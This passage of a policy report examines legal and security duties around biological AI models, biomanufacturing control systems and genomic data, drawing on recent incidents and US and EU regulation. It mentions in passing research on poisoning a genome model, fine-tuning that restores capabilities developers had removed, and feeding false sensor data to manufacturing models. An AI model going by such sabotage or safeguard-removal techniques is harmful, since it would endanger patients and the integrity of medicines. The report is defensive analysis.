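Boston Scientific, which makes pacemakers and other implants, detected an intrusion on 25 August 2026. In its *Update on recent cybersecurity incident* (2026), the company said that the attack had disrupted its ability to make products and to process and ship orders. Hospitals could still order electronically, but their orders waited in a queue.

The company found no effect on how implanted heart devices worked, or on remote monitoring that patients already had. But home equipment for patients with new implants could not be activated, so most new devices could not send data to the doctor. Small heart monitors placed under the skin could still record episodes, but a clinician had to read them in person.

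Boston Scientific had begun to resume shipping most products by 3 September, nine days after it detected the cyberattack. By 8 September its main distribution centres were working at or above normal levels and most factories had restarted, according to Insurance Journal's *Boston Scientific Says Unlikely to Meet 2026 Forecast After Cyberattack Disruption* (2026). The worst of the disruption therefore lasted about two weeks, though some manufacturing was still down then and the company no longer expected to meet its financial forecast for the year.

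The public response came mainly from Boston Scientific and its contractors, including the security firm CrowdStrike. CPO Magazine's *Cyber Attack Hits Cardiac Device Maker Boston Scientific, Disrupting Global Operations* (2026) reported that the company notified federal regulators. The Next Web's *Boston Scientific has disclosed a cybersecurity incident causing a global disruption* (2026) reported that it also filed a disclosure with the Securities and Exchange Commission a day after detecting the attack, but that agency's job is to protect investors. The American Hospital Association, a trade body, said it was monitoring the situation. The FDA, CISA and HHS appear to have made no public statement about what they did. They may have helped in private, but a hospital waiting for a pacemaker would have had to rely on the manufacturer for news.

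Although nothing suggests that the attackers targeted an AI model, the case matters for biological AI systems because they also depend on their makers' servers, which the health rules protect unevenly. Section 524B covers a device and its "related systems", which the FDA takes to include update servers that the maker controls. The service that activates home monitors might count for a newer device, but a warehouse's ordering system almost certainly would not. HIPAA requires a hospital to plan for the loss of its own patient data systems, but even the proposed 72-hour recovery target would not apply to a supplier's factory. A hospital that depends on one company's cloud service to interpret genomes needs its own backup in case that service is down for weeks, such as a contract with a second laboratory.

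## Duties in US bio-manufacturing

Section 524B does not cover most of the computers in a drug factory, because equipment such as a bioreactor controller is not a medical device. The FDA regulates those computers through good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules and 21 CFR Part 11, which covers electronic records. Both apply to private companies whether or not they take federal money. But the FDA wrote them to ensure the quality of medicines, and keeping intruders out is only part of that.

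### AI in a biologics plant

Many protein medicines are made in hamster cells. *Cyberbiosecurity for Biopharmaceutical Products* (Mantle, Rammohan and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual process. The manufacturer puts a gene for the medicine into the cells, picks a cell line that produces the medicine reliably and freezes a stock called the master cell bank. Descendants of those cells grow in bioreactors, where software controls feeding, temperature, acidity and oxygen.

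AI can help control the process by estimating quantities that are hard to measure directly. For example, a model can estimate how much sugar is left in the tank from the way the liquid scatters light, and the control software then adjusts the feed. A digital twin is a computer model of a particular bioreactor that takes in live measurements, so engineers can test a change on it before trying the change on the cells. Other models predict during a run whether the finished protein will meet its specification, days before the laboratory results arrive.

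An attacker can make these models give harmful instructions without altering them. If a falsified sensor reading shows that the cells are short of sugar, a correctly working model will overfeed them. Mantle and colleagues give the example of a perfusion bioreactor, which continuously takes in fresh nutrients while surplus cells flow out. Whoever controls the pumps controls how fast the cells grow and how much medicine they make.

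The same team, which included NIST and FDA staff, found it hard to imagine sabotage going undetected at an established plant that makes protein medicines in large batches. Such plants restrict access and test their products extensively. An intrusion could still make the company lose whole batches and lead to shortages. The team was more worried about cell and gene therapies, which manufacturers make in small batches with little history to compare them against.

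That confidence depends on tests that are independent of the control system. A manufacturer that releases medicine based on a model's prediction, without a separate laboratory test, loses one of the checks most likely to expose a corrupted model.

### Why patches wait

The FDA's *Innovative Technologies* page introduces a June 2025 white paper on operational technology in medical factories. It explains that consistent functioning has historically taken priority over cybersecurity in this equipment, so it can be hard to tell which devices are communicating, and when. *FDA Urges Secure Cyber Practices for Medical Product Manufacturing* (Alger, 2025) reports the white paper's finding that commercially available equipment rarely meets national or international security standards.

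Patching software takes longer in a drug factory than in an office because a patch can affect validation, the documented evidence that a process consistently makes a medicine that meets its specification. A patch might change how a controller times a valve or records a temperature, so the manufacturer has to assess the change, test it and write up the result. The IT services company centrexIT tells drug and device makers that after an attack they must revalidate every system change before restarting production. That is probably too strong, since the amount of testing depends on the risk, but revalidation can make recovery much slower.

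Timing is another problem, because a bioreactor run can last for weeks and restarting a controller partway through could ruin the batch. Some controllers also run on operating systems that no longer receive security updates.

Under GMP, a manufacturer can normally install a routine security patch through its own change procedures without asking the FDA first, although a change that might affect the medicine may need the agency's approval. The manufacturer can test the patch on a duplicate system and install it during a planned shutdown. Until then, it can separate the bioreactors from the office network and turn off remote access.

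Retraining an AI model is usually a bigger change than a software patch, because the new version may make different decisions about the same cells. A plant should keep the model's weights fixed between approved versions and regularly compare them with a stored copy. This is good practice for quality control, and the comparison would also reveal tampering.

### GMP and Part 11 as security rules

The closest thing to a cybersecurity rule in GMP is 21 CFR 211.68, on automatic and electronic equipment. It requires a drug manufacturer to:

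- check automated equipment routinely under a written programme
- control its computers so that only authorized staff can change production records
- check the accuracy of what goes into and comes out of the computers
- keep backup data safe from alteration and loss.

Part 11 applies when a company keeps FDA-required records electronically. The company must validate the system and limit access to it. It must also keep an audit trail, an automatic log that shows who created, changed or deleted each record and when, and that preserves earlier entries. The FDA applies Part 11 more narrowly than its text suggests. In 2003 the agency said it would not normally enforce some of these requirements, including validation and audit trails, as long as companies met the underlying GMP rules.

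These duties work well against an intruder who edits a batch record from an ordinary user's account, because the log will show the edit. They work less well against someone with an administrator's password who can switch off the log. They may not help at all if an attacker alters a sensor's signal before the computer records it, since the audit trail will preserve a false number. Neither regulation specifically requires a company to monitor its network for intruders or prepare for ransomware.

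The FDA has strong powers to enforce what the rules do require. It can inspect a factory, and the law treats a medicine made in breach of GMP as adulterated even if nothing is wrong with it. The agency can then go to court to seize the product or stop production.

### What the FDA has said about AI

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is non-binding, and the agency still listed it as a draft in March 2026. It covers AI that produces information to support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, points out that these decisions include a company's own steps to comply with good manufacturing practice (GMP). Franklin, Dworkin and Cowlishaw (2025), in *10 Practical Takeaways From FDA's Biopharma AI Guidance*, add that the draft extends to records a company would show an inspector.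 The draft can therefore cover a model used on the factory floor even if the company never sends the model's results to the FDA.

The FDA's draft guidance asks companies to judge a model's risk by how much it influences a decision and how serious a wrong decision would be, and then to gather evidence in proportion to that risk. For example, a manufacturer that uses AI to check how full each vial is has to back it up with independent quality checks, according to Xtalks' *How FDA's AI Draft Guidance Aims to Bring Transparency to Drug Development*. These checks are meant to catch an inaccurate model, but an independent measurement would also catch a sabotaged one.

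DLA Piper's *FDA Warning Letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the FDA for the first time cited a manufacturer for relying improperly on AI in its good manufacturing practice (GMP) work. The company was a small Michigan maker of homeopathic drugs. According to the FDA's warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), it had used AI agents to write its specifications, procedures and production records. It had also sold drugs without validating the process for making them. When inspectors raised this, the company replied that its AI agent had never told it that validation was required.

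The Purolea case was about paperwork, at a factory where the inspector also found insects and filth, and no AI was running the equipment. It matters more widely because the FDA told the company that an authorized person from its quality unit, the staff who approve or reject its medicines, must review and clear any AI output used in GMP work. Michael Davis, the acting head of the FDA's drug centre, said in remarks quoted by Health Law Advisor that this must happen before anyone acts on the output.

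That rule is reasonable for a written procedure, but nobody can review every decision of a model that adjusts a bioreactor's feed every minute. The FDA probably did not mean to rule out automatic control, which GMP has long allowed. Neither the letter nor Davis's remarks settle how the rule applies to such a model, but a sensible reading is that the quality unit should approve the model, its operating limits and each new version.

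More specific guidance may do so. In February 2026 the drug centre put AI in pharmaceutical manufacturing on its list of planned guidance (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA’s CDER agenda includes new guidance on digital health technologies*). By July it had added a document on checking the software of AI-based systems in drug factories (Eglovitch, *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*). The centre does not have to follow its list. Bilodeau (2026) also reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that turnover among the agency's leaders had made the pace of its AI plans uncertain.

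### When an attack concerns the drug regulator

An attack falls under GMP when it may have affected a batch, even if the medicine turns out to be fine. Mantle and colleagues describe an intruder who corrupts a freezer's digital temperature record. The master cell bank inside may be unharmed, but the manufacturer can no longer show that it is, so it has to investigate before using the cells. If the intruder had only copied the record, the medicine would be unaffected and GMP would require little in response.

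| Attack | What GMP requires | Other rules that may apply |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changes a bioreactor's temperature | An investigation before the company releases the batch | Computer-crime law |
| Ransomware destroys the records of a finished batch | The company must hold the batch unless it can recover the records | Computer-crime law, contracts with customers |
| Someone copies the process instructions or a model's weights | Usually nothing | Trade-secret law, disclosure to investors |
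| Ransomware stops the plant between batches | Usually nothing until production restarts | Drug-shortage law, disclosure to investors |

Under the drug-shortage law, makers of certain medicines, including life-supporting ones, must tell the FDA about an interruption in production that is likely to disrupt supply. The FDA can then look for other sources. But this duty does not require a company to secure its plant, and if a company fails to notify the FDA, the agency's main response is to publish a letter saying so.

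Theft can also make sabotage easier. A thief with a plant's process model may be able to work out how far to push a setting without triggering an alarm. A company that discovers such a theft should treat the plant as a possible next target, whether or not a regulator asks it to.

### Vaccines and enzymes

A bio-manufacturer's legal duties depend on what it sells, even though a factory that makes enzymes by fermentation may have much the same tanks and controllers as a vaccine plant. The table compares the duties for a vaccine, a human food ingredient and a laundry detergent enzyme.

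| | Vaccine | Food ingredient | Detergent enzyme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main federal overseer | FDA's biologics centre | FDA's food programme | Environmental Protection Agency, for some engineered microbes |
| Rule for control computers | Controlled access, accuracy checks and backups | Instruments must be accurate and well maintained | None equivalent |
| Part 11 | Applies | Does not apply to most food-safety records | Does not apply |
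| Deliberate contamination | No separate rule, but GMP controls and batch tests help | Most companies must plan against it | None equivalent |

Food makers have one duty that drug makers lack. The FDA's rule on intentional adulteration requires all but very small companies to find the steps at which someone could contaminate food and cause widespread harm, and to protect those steps. However, it requires them to consider how much physical access an attacker would have to the food, which is a poor guide to what someone could do over the internet. The rule also exempts animal feed, so a company that made the Illinois team's phytase would not have to follow it.

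It makes sense to regulate vaccines more strictly than detergent enzymes, because healthy people receive vaccines, while a bad batch of enzyme mostly results in poor washing. The case for treating the companies' AI models differently is weaker, because an enzyme company's protein model could be as useful to a thief as a vaccine maker's. None of the rules in the table protects the weights of either model.

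### The drug company, its contractor and its software supplier

Many drug companies pay contract manufacturers to make their products. The FDA told Purolea that it regards contractors as "extensions of the manufacturer" and that a drug's owner is responsible for its quality whatever the contract says. The contractor must also follow GMP, and the FDA can inspect its plant. A software supplier makes no medicine, so GMP does not apply to it directly and the FDA would not normally inspect it.

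Suppose a supplier sends a contract manufacturer an update to the model that controls feeding, and someone has tampered with the weights. The supplier was in the best position to prevent this, by adding a digital signature that shows whether anyone has altered the file. Probably only its contract requires it to do so. The contract manufacturer should check the signature and test the update before using it. The drug company has the final say on releasing the batch, so it needs to know that the model has changed. Otherwise it may approve the batch using evidence about an older version.

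DLA Piper advises companies that buy AI tools for regulated work to cover data integrity, validation, software changes and GMP compliance in their contracts. For security, the contract should also state who can connect to the plant remotely, how quickly the supplier must report a break-in and who pays for a lost batch. A drug company should put similar terms in its quality agreement, the document that divides GMP tasks between it and the contract manufacturer. That agreement can also state who must protect process instructions on their way to the factory, a responsibility the sector system doesn't assign to anyone.

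Even a well-defended plant depends on supplies from other companies. West Pharmaceutical Services makes stoppers and other packaging for injectable medicines. In May 2026, it said that ransomware had disrupted its systems for manufacturing, shipping and receiving products (Antoniuk, *Biotech giant Amgen says patient data stolen from third-party cloud systems*). A drug company that relied on West alone for stoppers could have been unable to package medicine it had already made.

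### NotPetya at Merck

The costliest known cyberattack on a drug manufacturer hit the American company Merck in June 2017, though it was not aimed at a drug manufacturer. Malware called NotPetya spread from the update system of a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world. It looked like ransomware but was built to destroy data. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military. At Merck, the malware infected more than 40,000 computers and halted some production.

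Merck reported that the attack reduced its 2017 sales by about $260 million, because it could not fill some orders, and added about $285 million in costs after subtracting early insurance payments. Sales fell by about another $150 million in 2018 as the company worked through the backlog. Merck also borrowed doses of Gardasil 9, its human papillomavirus vaccine, from a CDC stockpile, partly because of the shutdown and partly because demand had been higher than expected. There is no public evidence that the malware affected the quality of any medicine.

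Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its property insurers. Several refused to pay, arguing that the policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government. A New Jersey court ruled for Merck, and an appeals court agreed in May 2023 that the exclusion did not cover a cyberattack on a non-military company. The remaining insurers settled on undisclosed terms in January 2024, before the state's supreme court could hear the case. Insurers have since written clearer exclusions for attacks by governments, so other manufacturers should not assume that their policies would cover one.

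### The Tardigrade warning

BIO-ISAC warned of Tardigrade, malware that had infected two biomanufacturing sites in 2021. It said the malware could rewrite its own code to avoid detection and keep operating when cut off from the people controlling it. BIO-ISAC suspected a sophisticated attacker with an interest in the industry.

Other malware analysts doubted this. Some who examined the published sample identified it as Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for testing network defences that criminals often misuse. If they were right, the sites may have suffered an ordinary criminal intrusion. BIO-ISAC did not name the victims, so outsiders could not check what had happened.

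The infections may well have been real, but the public evidence does not establish that anyone built malware specifically for biomanufacturing. The episode is therefore weak support for any rule that assumes attackers have special tools for bioreactors. The precautions are much the same whether or not the malware was built for the industry. A plant should separate its production network from its office network and keep backups that an intruder cannot reach.

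### The theft from Amgen

Amgen, a large Californian biotechnology company, learned around 2 July 2026 that someone had got into data it stored with outside cloud providers. On 18 July it found that the stolen files included patients' personal and health information, according to Amgen's *Notice of Data Breach*, a letter to those affected. For some patients, the files also contained Social Security or bank account numbers.

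Amgen's *Form 8-K* (2026), a disclosure to investors signed on 31 July, says that the thief also took proprietary data. The company had decided on 29 July that the number of files and their possible sensitivity made the incident material, meaning important enough for investors to know about. It did not expect a material effect on its finances and had found no effect on its products or factories. Antoniuk reported in early August that Amgen had not said how the attacker got in or which cloud providers were involved, and that no criminal group had claimed responsibility.

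When Amgen filed the disclosure, it was still working out whether the thief had obtained intellectual property or research data. Even if the stolen files had included the full instructions for making a medicine, or a model that helps control the manufacturing process, GMP would not normally have required Amgen to tell the FDA as long as the medicine was unaffected.

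## Responsibility for biological models and datasets

The rules for healthcare, manufacturing and select agents may not apply to a company or university that only trains biological models, because it may have no patients, factory or listed pathogens. No federal law generally requires such a developer to protect its model's weights or training data. The Belfer Center finds that the United States has no federal framework for governing biological AI models.

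The developer may still have reasons to guard a private model. Trade-secret law protects weights only if their owner takes reasonable measures to keep them secret, so a company that leaves them on an open server could lose its claim against anyone who copies them. Customer contracts may also require security, as may the terms of access to restricted data, such as NIH's controlled-access genomes. But these are private incentives or conditions on particular data, and no government inspector routinely checks the weights.

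### Large companies and university laboratories

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading general-purpose models on servers they control. Customers' software sends requests to the models through an application programming interface (API), without copying the models. The companies can log those requests, refuse some of them and close suspicious accounts. They also employ security staff to protect the weights from theft, because they are very expensive to produce.

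University groups and nonprofits build many of the specialised models, often to publish them. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit in California, developed Evo 2 with academic and industry partners and released its weights for anyone to download. Unlike a chatbot, a specialised model takes in a sequence and returns a prediction or another sequence. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that such a model cannot assess the user's intent or refuse a request, so preventing misuse depends mostly on controls outside the model.

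The division between companies and universities is not absolute, since some companies share their models for noncommercial research. Google DeepMind first offered AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, only through a web server. After researchers objected, it released the code and let eligible noncommercial users request the weights. EvolutionaryScale sells access to its protein model ESM3 through an API but has published a smaller version for academic research.

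Little is known about how well developers secure specialised models. The research group Epoch AI reviewed about 370 models and estimated that only three percent have safeguards, based on whether the models' publications mentioned evaluations, access limits or filtered training data. These safeguards do not show how securely a developer stores the model's weights.

Large AI companies do not expect to fill this gap. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, says in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that they are not positioned to monitor the broader ecosystem of biological tools, though they can monitor how their own agents use those tools. This is a fair limit on their role, and it leaves universities responsible for the security of their own models.

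### After the weights are public

A model consists of code, training data and weights, and a developer can publish any of them separately. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains that withholding the weights may achieve little if the code and data are public, because anyone with enough skill and computing power could train an equivalent model.

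Anyone who downloads a model's published weights can run them offline, modify them and pass them on. Deleting the original does not affect these copies, and the developer cannot disable them remotely. A licence can forbid some uses, but to enforce it the developer would have to find the people breaking it and take them to court, possibly in another country.

Users can also remove a developer's safeguards. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants, out of its training data, so the model performed poorly on tasks involving human viruses. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that further training on such viruses restored some of the missing ability. A developer therefore has only one chance to decide whether to publish a model.

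After a model or dataset is published, corruption becomes the main concern, because theft no longer matters and an attack that shuts down one download site matters less when thousands of people have copies.

| What still needs protection | What an attacker could do | Who could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The official download | Replace the file with an altered one | The developer and the hosting service |
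| Adapted versions made by others | Publish a faulty version under a trusted-looking name | The hosting service, and the laboratory choosing a version |
| Training data | Corrupt it before the developer trains the next version | The database's maintainers and the developer |
| A version that runs online | Change its answers, or read users' unpublished sequences | Whoever runs the service |
| A laboratory's private version | Steal or alter the weights | The laboratory |

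A developer can digitally sign the file or publish its cryptographic hash so that users can confirm they have the right one. The hash should be somewhere other than the download page, because an intruder who took over that page could change both the file and the hash. A laboratory should keep its own copy of the version it tested instead of downloading the latest one each time. It should also check the file format, because files in some older formats can run hidden code when opened, while newer formats, such as safetensors, store only the numbers and basic information about them.

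These checks take little effort, but if someone poisoned the training data first, the developer will have unknowingly signed a faulty model. University models may also go unmaintained, because the students who built them may have graduated by the time somebody finds a fault, and the hosting service has usually promised only to store the file.

### State AI laws and a genome model

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful AI models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law defines "catastrophic risk" to include expert-level help with making a biological weapon, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. But the law covers models based on their size and generality, not on what they can do in biology.

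According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a "frontier model" under California's law must be trained on a broad dataset, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Its training must also have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). New York's law originally defined the term somewhat differently, but the state adopted California's language in March 2026, according to the Center for Data Innovation.

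Evo 2 is a useful test because it is one of the largest specialised models. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations for every parameter (a learned number in the model) and every unit of training data. The largest version of Evo 2 has about 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA:

6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about 2 percent of the legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Its developers would have needed roughly 45 times as much computing to reach the threshold, for example by making the model and the dataset each nearly seven times larger. The largest version of ESM3 used about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, or 1 percent of the threshold. Even a much bigger genome model might fall outside the law, because a model that produces only DNA sequences is arguably not designed for general output.

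Most of the duties also depend on revenue, applying only to "large frontier developers", which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The table shows how both tests apply to four developers.

| Developer | Trained a model above 10²⁶ operations? | Revenue above $500 million? | Most duties apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI company with a general-purpose model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
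| Drug company with a protein model the size of Evo 2 | No | Yes | No |
| University with a genome model | No | Possibly | No |
| Start-up that fine-tunes another company's general-purpose model | Not with its own computing | No | No |

The three laws do not cover the start-up because they define a developer by the computing power it has itself used or intends to use (KPMG, 2026). New York's law also excludes accredited universities engaged in academic research (KPMG, 2026). For now, that exclusion makes little difference to biology, since a university's biological model is very unlikely to use enough computing power for the law to apply.

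A company covered by the laws has a security duty. California requires it to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it protects unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but the company largely chooses its own level of protection. Illinois adds an outside check by requiring an independent auditor to examine a developer's safety practices every year, according to *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026). The governor signed that law on 6 July 2026.

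Even a covered company may not have to report theft alone, because California counts the theft or alteration of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured as a result. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments narrowed certain kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm.

California's legislators wrote into the law that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The state's technology department must review the law's definitions every year. Lowering the threshold would be a poor solution, because one low enough to include Evo 2 would also catch many text models with no special ability in biology, while a small model trained on unusually dangerous data could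 still fall below it.

### Sending genomic data abroad

The Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive personal data, which took effect in April 2025, applies directly to private biological datasets, whether or not their owner takes federal money. It restricts deals that would give countries of concern access to large amounts of Americans' data. Those countries are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The rule also covers many people and companies tied to them, such as a firm half owned by a Chinese company.

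The thresholds depend on the kind of data:

- **Human genomic data:** more than 100 US persons
- **Data on a person's proteins, RNA or the chemical marks that regulate genes:** more than 1,000 US persons
- **Other personal health data:** more than 10,000 US persons.

A company must add up its transactions with the same foreign party over 12 months, so it cannot avoid the limit by sending 60 genomes in March and 60 in June. It also cannot avoid the limit by removing names or encrypting the files.

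The rule would forbid a start-up with genomes from 150 American patients from hiring a contractor in China to label them if the contractor could access the genomes, even on a server in the United States. A contract involving only 80 genomes would fall below the threshold. The rule is less strict about ordinary health records. A company can give a covered contractor, employee or investor access to them if it meets security requirements written by CISA, a rare case of CISA's requirements binding a private company.

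The US person or organisation making the deal is responsible for complying. The Justice Department can demand records, seek civil penalties and prosecute wilful violations, but it does not approve each transfer in advance. To limit the burden on research, the rule exempts work under federal grants and contracts, along with some clinical trials and data needed for drug approval. A privately funded start-up may therefore face a ban that does not apply to a university's federally funded project, which reverses the usual pattern. NIH separately bars institutions in the same countries from its controlled-access data.

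The rule is much less useful against hackers because it governs deals that an organisation knowingly makes and does not create a general duty to keep intruders out. It also covers only human data, not datasets of enzymes, crops or bacteria, and it expressly excludes pathogen data within human datasets.

The rule is harder to apply to model weights. One of its examples is a chatbot that can reproduce the health data it was trained on. Knowingly licensing that chatbot to a covered person can count as a prohibited transfer. The same could apply to a genomic model that has memorised patients' sequences, so its developer should test for memorisation before offering it abroad.

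### Company safety frameworks

The remaining arrangements are voluntary. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a similar document. Each company tests its models for dangerous abilities, including help with biological weapons, and promises stronger safeguards as those abilities grow. The safeguards include restrictions on what users can do and protection of the model weights from theft.

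The company is responsible for security and, outside the new state laws, oversees its own compliance. It decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it can change the thresholds. The Belfer Center cites Anthropic, which in February 2026 replaced commitments to pause development with reporting and plans for reducing risk. Publishing the commitments at least lets outsiders notice such a change, and Illinois's audits should make it harder for a covered company to ignore its promises.

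Researchers bear some of the burden of safeguards, because a model may refuse legitimate questions about viruses and a company may limit access to its most capable tools. OpenAI has restricted public access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, and plans to sponsor its use by vetted biodefence organisations and by the US and allied governments. A small laboratory working on an obscure crop disease might struggle to qualify.

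These frameworks do not cover models that other organisations built. If a university connects its own protein model to a company's chatbot, the company's framework may protect the chatbot's weights, but the university still has to protect the protein model's weights.

### Tiered access to biological models

Carter and Butchello propose that developers base access on risk. They would give more people access through an API than through a download, because an API lets the host monitor how people use the model and keep its safeguards in place.

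| Risk level | Example | Who could download the whole model | Who could use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will bind to others | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A broad protein or genome model with no experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | A model that designs variants of a virus used in gene therapy | Those users, if they have a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
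| 4, high | A model trained on high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments | Those users, if they have a specific project that needs it | Those users, if they have a reason |

At level 2, a developer would confirm a user's email address or phone number and check that the user belongs to a relevant institution or group. Level 3 adds a stronger identity check, such as a video call, and requires evidence that the user is part of the scientific community. At level 4, the developer would also verify the project, for instance by checking grant documents. ESM-2, the model behind the Illinois enzyme, would probably fit level 2, so the scheme is stricter than current practice for at least some popular models.

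The duty holder would be the developer or a platform that hosts models for many developers. Either would have to pay for computing, legal advice and staff to check users. A university group with a high turnover of students might struggle to keep even a simple registration system going. National laboratories have the money and computers, but some foreign scientists might not trust a platform run by the US government. One person interviewed for the project said some scientists might hesitate to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests would expose them to funding cuts or intimidation.

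No outside body would check compliance unless a funder, journal or government chose to. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that decisions about users would ultimately depend on good-faith judgement.

The scheme is meant to prevent misuse and helps less against theft. Monitoring an API could reveal a stolen account if it suddenly sends thousands of requests. But every approved download creates another copy for someone to steal, and the suggested checks cover who the users are and why they want the model, but not how well they secure their computers. Developers could also ask for evidence of this. A better option for the riskiest models, which Carter and Butchello also raise, is to let approved users work with the weights on a protected system that prevents downloading.

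### Restricting the most dangerous datasets

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in February, proposes controls that would apply before a developer obtains the data. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues describe a version of the proposal in more detail. The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, numbered 0 to 4. Level 0 contains the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. The higher levels contain data that could help a model learn what makes viruses more dangerous, such as measurements linking genetic changes to how easily a virus spreads.

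The controls increase with the level. At level 1, the data provider would manage access and keep logs. Level 2 would add accredited identities and hardware keys, physical devices that users need to log in. At levels 3 and 4, researchers would need approval and work inside a trusted research environment, a secure system where they run their code without taking the data away. Staff would check results before letting them out of the system, and could stop researchers from exporting the weights of a model trained there.

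Under the proposed system, a project's lead researcher would classify the data before collecting any. An institutional or regional committee would review that decision. A new Pathogen Data Board would write the rules and examine the most worrying experiments itself. Unlike a funding condition, the system would also bind private laboratories. Congress would have to create it, so nobody has these duties yet. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that NIH could start sooner with its own version, which would presumably bind only the institutions it funds.

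The few laboratories that produce such data would bear most of the cost. Secure computing on the scale that AI training needs is expensive, so under the proposal Congress would fund a shared platform. The controls could also delay research. NIH committees can take months to decide who may use controlled genomic data, and researchers find the committees' decisions hard to appeal. The proposal therefore includes guaranteed deadlines and an independent appeal, and would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a serious outbreak.

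The scientific case for data controls is plausible but incomplete. Leaving viral data out of the training of Evo 2 and ESM3 weakened both models on tasks involving viruses, which suggests that such controls can work. However, the levels rest on the assumption that measurements of how viruses behave matter more than sequences alone. Some models already predict viral fitness from sequences, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise the levels if models could learn enough from sequences. The restrictions would also apply only to new data, because existing public datasets are as hard to recall as published model weights.

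This proposal would do more than the others against attacks on data. Signed logs would show who changed a dataset, and limits on downloads would slow a thief with a stolen password. The provider could also plant decoy records that no honest researcher would have reason to open. A company could adopt these measures for its private enzyme data without waiting for a Pathogen Data Board.

### Openness and restriction

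Scientists have good reasons to publish their models. Others can repeat a result only if they can run the same version, and a company may change or withdraw a model it offers through an API. Open weights also help laboratories that cannot afford to train their own model or pay for access. Publication helps defensive research too. The University of Texas team could study poisoning in small versions of Evo 2 partly because its developers had published so much about the model.

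Openness has some security advantages too. Many people can inspect an open model, and a laboratory that suspects its copy is corrupt can compare it with someone else's. The laboratory can also keep using its copy if the developer goes bankrupt or is hit by ransomware.

Restriction is harder to judge because its benefit is preventing attacks, and attacks that never happen cannot be observed. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2024 assessment that found little evidence that open weights added much to the most commonly cited risks of misuse. But that assessment covered open models in general, and models have advanced considerably since. A developer that releases weights and waits for clear evidence of harm cannot take them back once the evidence arrives. This is the strongest reason to be cautious with the few models at the highest risk levels.

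Offering a model through an API avoids some of the conflict between security and access. A student without a powerful computer may find a free online service more useful than downloadable weights, so restricting the weights does not always mean fewer users. But affiliation checks tend to favour established universities over new or poorer institutions, especially in the global South. A developer can reduce that bias by accepting other evidence, such as a reasonable explanation of the user's work, and by having a person review doubtful cases.

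Withholding model weights may only delay access to restricted tools if AI agents learn to rebuild them from published papers, a risk the Frontier Model Forum also raises. Controls on scarce experimental data might stay effective for longer, because agents cannot download unpublished measurements.

These arguments favour open release of most biological models and strict control of a few. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that developers of advanced AI should base release decisions on demonstrated safety and the context of use, not on ideology or precedent. Most proposals for data controls also accept this balance. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that the scientists behind the February proposal want most biological data to stay open.

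A research group should decide whether to publish a model's weights before training begins, while it can still choose its data and budget for an API. If it plans to publish them, it should check what its funder and journal require and name someone to maintain the official copy after the project ends. If it plans to keep them private, it needs to name someone to protect them, because in most cases the law does not make anyone responsible for doing so.

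## How the rules differ in the EU, the UK and elsewhere

Most US security duties depend on what an organisation handles, what it sells or who funds it. The European Union has similar rules, but also a general cybersecurity law that applies to organisations based on their industry and size. For each jurisdiction, the practical question is who is responsible for securing a laboratory, a hospital, a factory and an AI model, and under which law.

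### NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity law

The second Network and Information Security Directive (NIS2) covers 18 sectors. A directive sets goals that member states must meet through their own laws, so a German hospital's duties come from a German statute. That statute took effect in December 2025, more than a year after the EU's deadline.

The directive reaches much of biology:

- hospitals and other healthcare providers, public or private
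- companies that research and develop medicines
- manufacturers of medicines, medical devices and diagnostic tests
- EU reference laboratories, which support national public-health laboratories
- research organisations whose main goal is applied research for commercial use.

NIS2 may also cover makers of industrial enzymes, as chemical manufacturers. It generally applies only to organisations with at least 50 staff, or with both turnover and a balance sheet above €10 million.

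These organisations must assess the risks to the computer systems they use and take proportionate measures, such as backups, access controls and checks on suppliers. NIS2 defines security as protecting the confidentiality, integrity, authenticity and availability of stored data. It does not mention biological models, but a drug company's model weights and the instructions for its robots are stored data. On a plain reading, the company must protect both. No general US federal law requires this.

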